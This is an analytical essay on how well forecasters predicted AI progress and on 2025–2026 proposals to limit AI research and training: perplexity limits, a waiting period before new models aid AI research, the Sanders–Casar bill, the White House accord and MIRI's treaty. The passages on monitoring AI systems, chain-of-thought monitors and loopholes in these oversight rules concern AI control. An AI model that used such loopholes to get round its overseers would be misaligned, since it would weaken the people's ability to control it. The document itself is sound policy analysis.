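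A much larger contest than Steinhardt's began in 2022 with 169 participants, including experts in AI or other risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results of the first 38 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three language and mathematics tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

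The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about everything. They expected machines to remove 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of that year.

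| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
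| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they assumed that once scores start to climb, they soon reach the ceiling. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores that might attract scrutiny. The forecasters were least accurate on revenue, although the survey's starting figure was out of date and made the growth look larger than it was.

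Predicting a score on a chosen test is still much easier than predicting which research will raise it. Someone deciding whether to publish a method faces four more obstacles, the first of which is the size of the experiment.

### Some methods only pay off at scale

Suppose an established method's loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method's falls by 15%. In a pilot experiment, the new method's loss is 10% higher than the established method's, so a team that stopped there would drop the new method. With ten times the compute, its loss is still 4% higher, but with a hundred times it is 2% lower, and with ten thousand times it is 12% lower.

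A careful team could run experiments at several sizes and compare the slopes. But a reviewer who had read Baidu's 2017 study would have expected a better design to lower the curve without making it steeper, and would have assumed that the transformer's advantage in translation was roughly the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the transformer's steeper slope until eight years later.

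### Emergent abilities

Even a team that predicts a model's loss correctly may not know what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's smaller versions scored almost nothing on a set of arithmetic problems, but the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. On another test, GPT-3 could not tell whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that this was because it processes text in only one direction, but Google's PaLM, which has the same one-way design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on that test.

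Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that one token is right | Loss per token (−ln p) | Chance that all ten are right |
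|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Scores in the first column rise steadily, while those in the last stay near zero and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump became a gradual rise. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large public collection of tasks appeared under just two strict ways of scoring. By scoring ordinary image networks strictly enough, they could make those networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

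This explains many of the curves, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. An answer with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to someone who needs the sum, so for that person the jump is real. The early improvement is also hard to detect. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions. To see progress sooner, a forecaster must already have chosen the task and devised a score for it that gives partial credit.

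Later attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves when they compared many public models by general capability. The same year, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer's group then found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict task scores by extending a simple trend and found that this worked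 in only 39% of cases.

The 2023 reply was right that strict scoring exaggerates many jumps, but it did not make abilities predictable in general. Du's result matters most for anyone who wants to infer a model's abilities from its loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is an old IBM measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word. The third column converts the essay's figures to perplexity, assuming they are natural logarithms, the usual choice for training loss. If they are base-2 logarithms, the perplexities are 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69.

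| Pretrained model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the resulting systems could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Begin settling open problems in mathematics |

The differences are small per token, but they compound. Over a typical 20-token line of code, the latest of these models gives the correct text about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it (e^(20 × 0.23)).

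All the figures come from tests on OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says the test data is a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on that measure most, but he admits it would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on other kinds of text. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code, later ones might predict it better for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

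Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Loss is an average over millions of tokens, so it does not show which tokens the model has learned to predict better. The same fall in loss could come from guessing variable names more accurately or from following a program's logic, and only the second is likely to help with a proof. An ability may also stay hidden until someone finds the right prompt or trains the model further. GPT-4 could already reason in steps to some extent, and OpenAI later built its reasoning models by training that ability further. According to the blog thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which point on the graph.

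Pachocki expects further surprises at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not claim to know what they will be. He wants developers to use this measure when they agree on limits. There are several objections to using it that way.

The most serious limitation is that it covers only pretraining. Training a model to reason at length before answering can improve its results enormously without lowering its perplexity, as OpenAI acknowledges. As thezvi points out, the company's own graph shows GPT-5.2 as barely better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Anyone relying on the graph alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

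Models also divide text into tokens differently, which can change their log-perplexities even when they predict the text equally well. Suppose two models give the same file the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 300. If one divides the file into 330 tokens and the other into 300 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and critics worry that the graph does not correct for this. If it doesn't, part of the long flat stretch after GPT-4 may come from the change.

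Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead, since that number is the same for every model. If the file in the example has 1,200 bytes, both models score about 0.36 bits per byte. Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models. That score is comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's way of dividing text and OpenAI's data, which other companies do not have.

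There is not much of that data either. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it kept only a small amount of text out of training. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can score well by predicting a programmer's mistakes as reliably as the correct code. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that limit, a small improvement may matter more than a large one did earlier.

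The measure seems good for comparing a company's successive pretrained models, as long as the data and the tokens stay the same. The evidence linking it to particular abilities is much weaker because it comes from only a few models from one company. Those models also differed in their later training, which may explain the mathematical results as much as a loss of 0.76 does.

### Combinations of distant fields

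A person judging a paper also has to guess what others will combine it with. On 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper on translation appeared online, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted a paper on learning from human preferences, which they tested on simulated robots and video games. They taught one simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare about 900 pairs of short clips. Five years later, ChatGPT combined methods from both papers with text from the internet and chips designed for graphics.

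An expert on translation had little reason to read the backflip paper. The translation paper and the backflip paper appeared at the same conference that year, along with almost 700 others, which makes about 230,000 possible pairs and 50 million sets of three. Most combinations are useless, and some of the important ones include work that does not exist yet. Minerva is a milder example because its ingredients were all public before June 2022, but the forecasters still thought it very unlikely that anyone would combine them so successfully within the year.

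### The papers that hindsight forgets

Histories of AI make it look easier than it was to predict which research would matter, because they start from today's systems and trace the successful papers back. The awards at the 2017 conference are a useful check, since the organisers had to choose the best papers without hindsight. They gave awards to a method for playing poker, a statistical test and a technique for making training less sensitive to variation in the data, but not to the transformer. Researchers outside the committee were much more excited about capsule networks, a design by Geoffrey Hinton, than about most papers there, but capsule networks have contributed very little to general AI.

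The same conference gave the GPT-3 paper one of its best-paper awards in 2020. Experts can recognise an important result once somebody has demonstrated it at full scale, but by then the methods behind it have usually been public for years.

If important papers are rare, early screening would produce mostly false alarms even with an accurate reviewer. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 papers in a year, and five of them later matter a great deal to general AI. A reviewer catches four of the five and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest, which is far better than forecasters' record gives reason to expect. The reviewer would still flag about 504 papers, and about 500 of them, or more than 99%, would be false alarms.

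To replace these invented numbers, someone would have to take all the papers that looked as promising as the transformer did in 2017 and count how many came to matter. A list of successes shows that narrow research can turn into something general, but not how often it does.

### What forecasters can predict

Forecasters do best with quantities that have followed a trend for years, such as pretraining loss and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The length of task that AI can complete has also followed a trend, but small differences in its growth rate soon lead to large differences in the forecast. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. That length would reach 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, or 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November.

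Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. But the February measurement was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Her original forecast may be about right on the new tasks and far too low on the old ones.

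Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. A job that takes a person a year is usually a collection of shorter jobs, so a system that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects if it divides them up well.

Trends in task length do not show which tasks AI will be able to do next. In January Cotra estimated an 80% chance that AI would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake, by the end of the year. In August, when AI was already solving the open mathematics questions, Planned Obsolescence reported finding no clear case of an AI organising such a party. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while progress in logistics and video roughly matched them.

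Pachocki saw his company's models suddenly start solving mathematics problems, and he thinks a similar burst of improvements to pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. It is too early to tell whether he is right, but the comparison with mathematics is imperfect. A computer can check a proof soon after a model writes it, whereas the value of a pretraining method may not be clear until someone pays for a large training run.

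A good record on short-term questions does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmark scores also would not help an editor decide whether to publish a new translation paper, because an average trend does not identify which papers will continue it.

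## 2025–2026: proposals to limit research itself

The main AI laws passed by the end of 2026 apply to products, very large training runs and the companies that pay for those runs. They don't require an editor to make that decision. Several newer proposals would regulate earlier stages of development, and one would ban a good deal of the research itself.

### What present law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development done before a system is put on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as free and open-source systems that fall outside its high-risk, banned and disclosure categories. Developers of open-weight general models can skip some of the required documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training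 has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Both laws increase disclosure by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

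The larger translation network of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about 1/430,000 of the European threshold and 1/4,300,000 of the American ones. Baidu's 2015 speech recogniser needed a similar amount, and the 2019 routing network almost certainly needed less. Google earns far more than $500 million a year, but the revenue test matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model, and the duties concern that model rather than the company's papers.

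US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer who emails an unpublished chip design to a colleague abroad may need a licence. But the regulations exclude published information, and also fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. The government can still control who uses a model, though this would not stop anyone from reading a paper about how to build one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

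### Shared limits on perplexity

When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures in November 2026, he proposed that AI companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not go past it until people could understand and monitor AI systems well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The companies would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up with pretraining, according to OpenAI's essay.

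A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it applies to the result of training. A company that learns to train with half the compute reaches the limit sooner but can't avoid it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure. Sam Altman backed the proposal and suggested that companies could discuss it under an accord they had signed at the White House in September.

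The main objection is that very little of the proposal is settled. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, and PYMNTS adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Because perplexity covers only pretraining, a company that reached the limit could shift its spending to reinforcement learning, unless the unnamed "other measurements" covered that too.

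### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Dario Amodei's proposal deals with the feedback loop between AI tools and AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support. Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable."

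Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period, and the law would apply only to frontier companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

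How much this would slow a company depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it lets researchers work 25% faster than the old one did. In 90 days of waiting, they would use the old model to do work that would take 72 days with the new one, so they would lose 18 days. If the new model would have tripled their speed, they would lose 60 days. The wait therefore, sensibly, slows research only a little while each model is a modest improvement, and slows it more if the feedback loop starts to run away. Anthropic's 14 days would mean a delay of less than three days in the first case and about nine in the second.

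Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, fears that incumbents would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The Sanders–Casar bill and the White House accord

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill on September 23, 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that companies would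 need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and could forfeit intellectual property connected to a violation.

The bill's scope depends heavily on what counts as superintelligence, which its sponsors have described in two ways. Their summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both also include systems that could disempower humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some general models already on sale meet the first description, but that would be harder to argue under the second. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes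 the broader wording from the sponsors' announcement in early September, so they may have narrowed it before introducing the bill.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. It reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but President Trump opposes a ban. He told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

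Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, with attention to computer security, biology and chemical threats.
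2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that people fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four commitments concerns publishing or withholding research. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The accord is still useful as a place to negotiate, which is how Altman wants to use it.

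### MIRI's draft treaty

The strictest proposed limits on research come from MIRI, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its own results secret. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would track AI chips, including any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used for training.

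The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. MIRI includes research on more efficient training methods because a limit on compute becomes less effective if people keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

MIRI proposes the treaty because it believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and someone who shares that belief will accept large sacrifices to prevent it. The main objection is that the treaty would stop a lot of ordinary science, including research on efficient training, which lets hospitals and small universities build models they can afford. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

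### Review before publication and controlled access

A milder way to limit research is to review it before it starts, as biologists do with dangerous pathogens. Under a US policy issued in 2024, federally funded researchers check each project against a list of pathogens and toxins and a list of worrying results, such as making a disease spread more easily. If it matches, a committee at their institution reviews it, and the funding agency must approve a plan for reducing the risk. Reviewers can therefore influence the experiment as well as the paper.

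Even in biology, oversight has large gaps. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight, and that researchers can avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint. They also tested whether software could do the first screening. A search for listed pathogens, techniques and policy terms reduced 52,713 biology preprints to 2,361. A language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, in three separate runs. Of these, 232 averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the other selected papers were similar, the screening would flag roughly 550 papers, or about 1% of all the preprints.

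The scores were not very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between runs ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the minimum statisticians recommend for firm conclusions. Sharma and colleagues also had no large-scale check by human experts. Still, narrowing 52,713 papers to 550 makes a human reviewer's job much easier.

Structured access restricts models instead of papers. Under this approach, which Toby Shevlane set out in 2022, a developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service it controls, where it can refuse suspicious requests or close accounts. Researchers sometimes get deeper access than ordinary customers. Most leading companies already work this way, and the approach is well suited to preventing misuse. Its weakness is that the developer decides which researchers to trust, including those who want to criticise the developer.

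### Would any of these rules have caught the two papers?

The table shows how each rule would have applied to two earlier papers if the rule had been in force at the time. The transformer paper of 2017 presented a better translation system, and a routing paper of 2019 presented the leave-one-out estimator, which developers later used to train language models.

| Rule | Translation paper (2017) | Routing paper (2019) | Harmless work it would also affect |
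|---|---|---|---|
| EU, California and New York laws | No | No | No papers |
| White House accord | No | No | No papers |
| Perplexity limit | No | No | Ordinary uses of the models it delays |
| Waiting period | No | No | Some company research, for up to 90 days |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps general models already in use |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Probably | Probably | A large share of machine learning |
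| Life-science review, existing lists | No | No | No AI papers, or almost none |
| Review with a new list for AI | Probably | Perhaps | Possibly hundreds of papers a year |
| Structured access | No | No | No papers |

**The perplexity limit** would not have applied to either paper when it came out, and it would have captured the later effects of only one. The transformer, which came from translation research, made pretraining far more efficient, so every language model built on it would have reached the limit sooner, and the limit would have reflected that research's full contribution even if nobody had recognised it. The routing method is used after pretraining and barely affects perplexity, so its contribution would not have counted towards the limit even once it was part of a general system.

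**The waiting period** could not have applied in 2017 or 2019, because people did the research. The routing paper shows a loophole that would matter if a new model did the research today. During the wait, a company could have the model work on delivery routes, since that is not work on a frontier model. The model might find a more efficient way to learn from scored attempts, and the company could use that method in its next language model as soon as an engineer noticed the connection. A regulator could close the loophole by banning all research on training methods during the wait, but that would also delay work on speech recognition and protein design.

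The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to AI systems, and neither a translator that can also divide sentences into phrases nor a network that plans a route through 20 places is anywhere near superintelligence. The pause might have covered the translator if officials had defined "advanced AI" as any system that leads its field. They are more likely to define it by general or dangerous capabilities, which a translator doesn't have.

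MIRI's treaty comes closest to covering both papers, since both reported more efficient training. But in 2017 an official could reasonably have decided that translation had nothing to do with superintelligence. To be sure of covering the translation paper, the treaty would have to cover efficient training for any purpose. It would then also cover the connections that made deep image networks trainable, Baidu's code for training on many chips, and a large part of the research at every machine learning conference.

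The 2017 conference where the transformer appeared accepted about 680 papers. If a third of them proposed a better way to design or train a network, the treaty would have blocked more than 220 papers in order to block the two whose methods were later combined in ChatGPT. Blocking the routing paper would have achieved very little, because a similar baseline had already been published.

Life-science reviewers using their existing lists would have passed both papers. Sharma and colleagues included 500 random papers from a preprint server that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and those papers scored an average of 0.001 out of 5. AI reviewers would need their own list of worrying results. They might check whether a method halves the compute needed for a given result, whether it works on more than one kind of task, and whether its advantage grows with size. The transformer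 meets the first condition and arguably the second, since its designers also tested it on grammar, but nobody had measured the third. The routing paper meets the second and third poorly, so a reviewer would probably let it through.

A looser list would cover the routing paper and many others, and somebody would have to judge each one. A reviewer in biology can at least name the disease of concern. A reviewer in AI would have only a vague suspicion, so a cautious one would delay useful work and a lenient one would approve nearly everything.

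**Structured access** would not have restricted either paper. People who use Google's online translator never receive its weights, but anyone can read how the transformer works. A company could extend structured access to methods by showing them only to approved outsiders. That would have kept the transformer from OpenAI for a while, and from every university whose researchers were not approved.

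### Training runs are easier to find than ideas

A government that wants to slow general AI can regulate large training runs instead of papers. Few companies can pay for a frontier run, and inspectors can visit the buildings that house the chips. The routing experiment, however, needed so little equipment that a ban on it would have depended mostly on researchers choosing to obey.

Rules on training runs also affect harmless work less than limits on research do, because a speech group or a logistics company will almost never come near 10²⁶ operations. They don't require anyone to predict which ideas will matter, because if a method proves important, companies will eventually use it in a large run, where the rule applies.

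However, better methods weaken a fixed compute threshold. At the estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold. A developer could then avoid the law with a model as capable as one the law covers now. The estimate is very uncertain, so the figure after two years could be anywhere from about 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵.

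Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If lawmakers want to watch the most advanced models, a fixed number can work for years, because the leading companies also keep using more compute. If they want to watch models with a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a fixed number will eventually be too high to cover them all. The European Commission can change its threshold as methods improve, and California's technology department must review that state's definitions every year. But each time lawmakers lower a threshold, they extend the rules to smaller developers, including some that pose little danger.

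The best argument for MIRI's limits on research is that better methods would erode a cap on compute. If training runs were capped at 10²⁴ operations but methods kept improving at the same rate, a permitted run would match a 10²⁶ run today in about four and a half years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the largest gains that Gundlach measured depend on scale. At very small scale, efficiency improved only about 20-fold in 11 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 17 years. The true figure for runs near 10²⁴ may lie in between. A cap on compute would therefore slow the gains that erode it, and some of the research restrictions might not be needed for many years.

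Capability thresholds avoid the problem in principle. Amodei prefers them to compute caps, and would have the government block models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety, though he has not proposed any numbers. But a regulator can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, and can measure most capabilities only afterwards.

### Enforcement, speech and competition

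Even proposals that cover only a few large companies are hard to enforce. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and that audits have little force unless failing one has consequences. He adds that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

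Supporters can reply that imperfect checks have worked elsewhere. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for coordinating a slowdown. Inspectors could count chips as they could missiles, and could examine a company's records to see what its newest model had been used for during a waiting period. They could not count ideas, so the comparison supports limits on training far better than limits on research. To enforce limits on research, a government would have to rely heavily on interviews and on employees willing to report their colleagues.

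In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, could publish the code of an encryption program without a government licence. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the question was settled. A translation method would be harder to suppress than bomb designs or encryption code.

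In a European example from 2012, the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his bird flu paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether such controls were proper. The episode frightened many scientists because the exemption for basic research was narrower than they had assumed.

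A government can avoid most of this conflict by attaching conditions to its grants, as the US policy on pathogens does, and a company can restrict its own employees, as Google DeepMind has done. A short delay is also less burdensome than a ban. But a rule based on federal grants would have missed both papers in the test, because Google funded the translation research and ORTEC, a Dutch company, funded the routing research.

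Le Pogam's worry about incumbents applies more to some rules than to others. Amodei's law would burden the largest companies and exempt small ones, so the waiting period by itself seems unlikely to shut out a start-up. A secrecy rule would be much worse. If Google had been forbidden to publish the transformer but allowed to use it, Google would have kept a method equivalent to having hundreds of times more compute, while universities went without it. MIRI's treaty avoids this unfairness by stopping the companies as well. Any weaker rule on publication would need to give outside researchers some way to see what the companies know, or it would give official approval to the secrecy that already exists.

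The remaining objection is that research would move to other countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei replies that export controls on chips can preserve the American lead while companies take more care. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, Freedom Bunker reports. If a company released two new models a year and each made research 25% faster, two 90-day waits would delay research by about 36 days, which such a lead could absorb. If each model tripled the speed of research, the waits would delay it by 120 days, a large part of the lead, though the case for waiting is also strongest when models improve research that quickly.

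An American ban on publishing would leave American companies free to read foreign papers, and Chinese developers have released some of the most useful recent methods, including GRPO. The United States would therefore lose less knowledge than people often suppose, but its universities could no longer publish their own methods. A ban on the research itself would need almost every capable country to join, because one group outside the agreement could publish a method for everyone. Two master's students were enough to undo OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and they had to train a large model to do it, whereas spreading a training method would only have required posting a paper.
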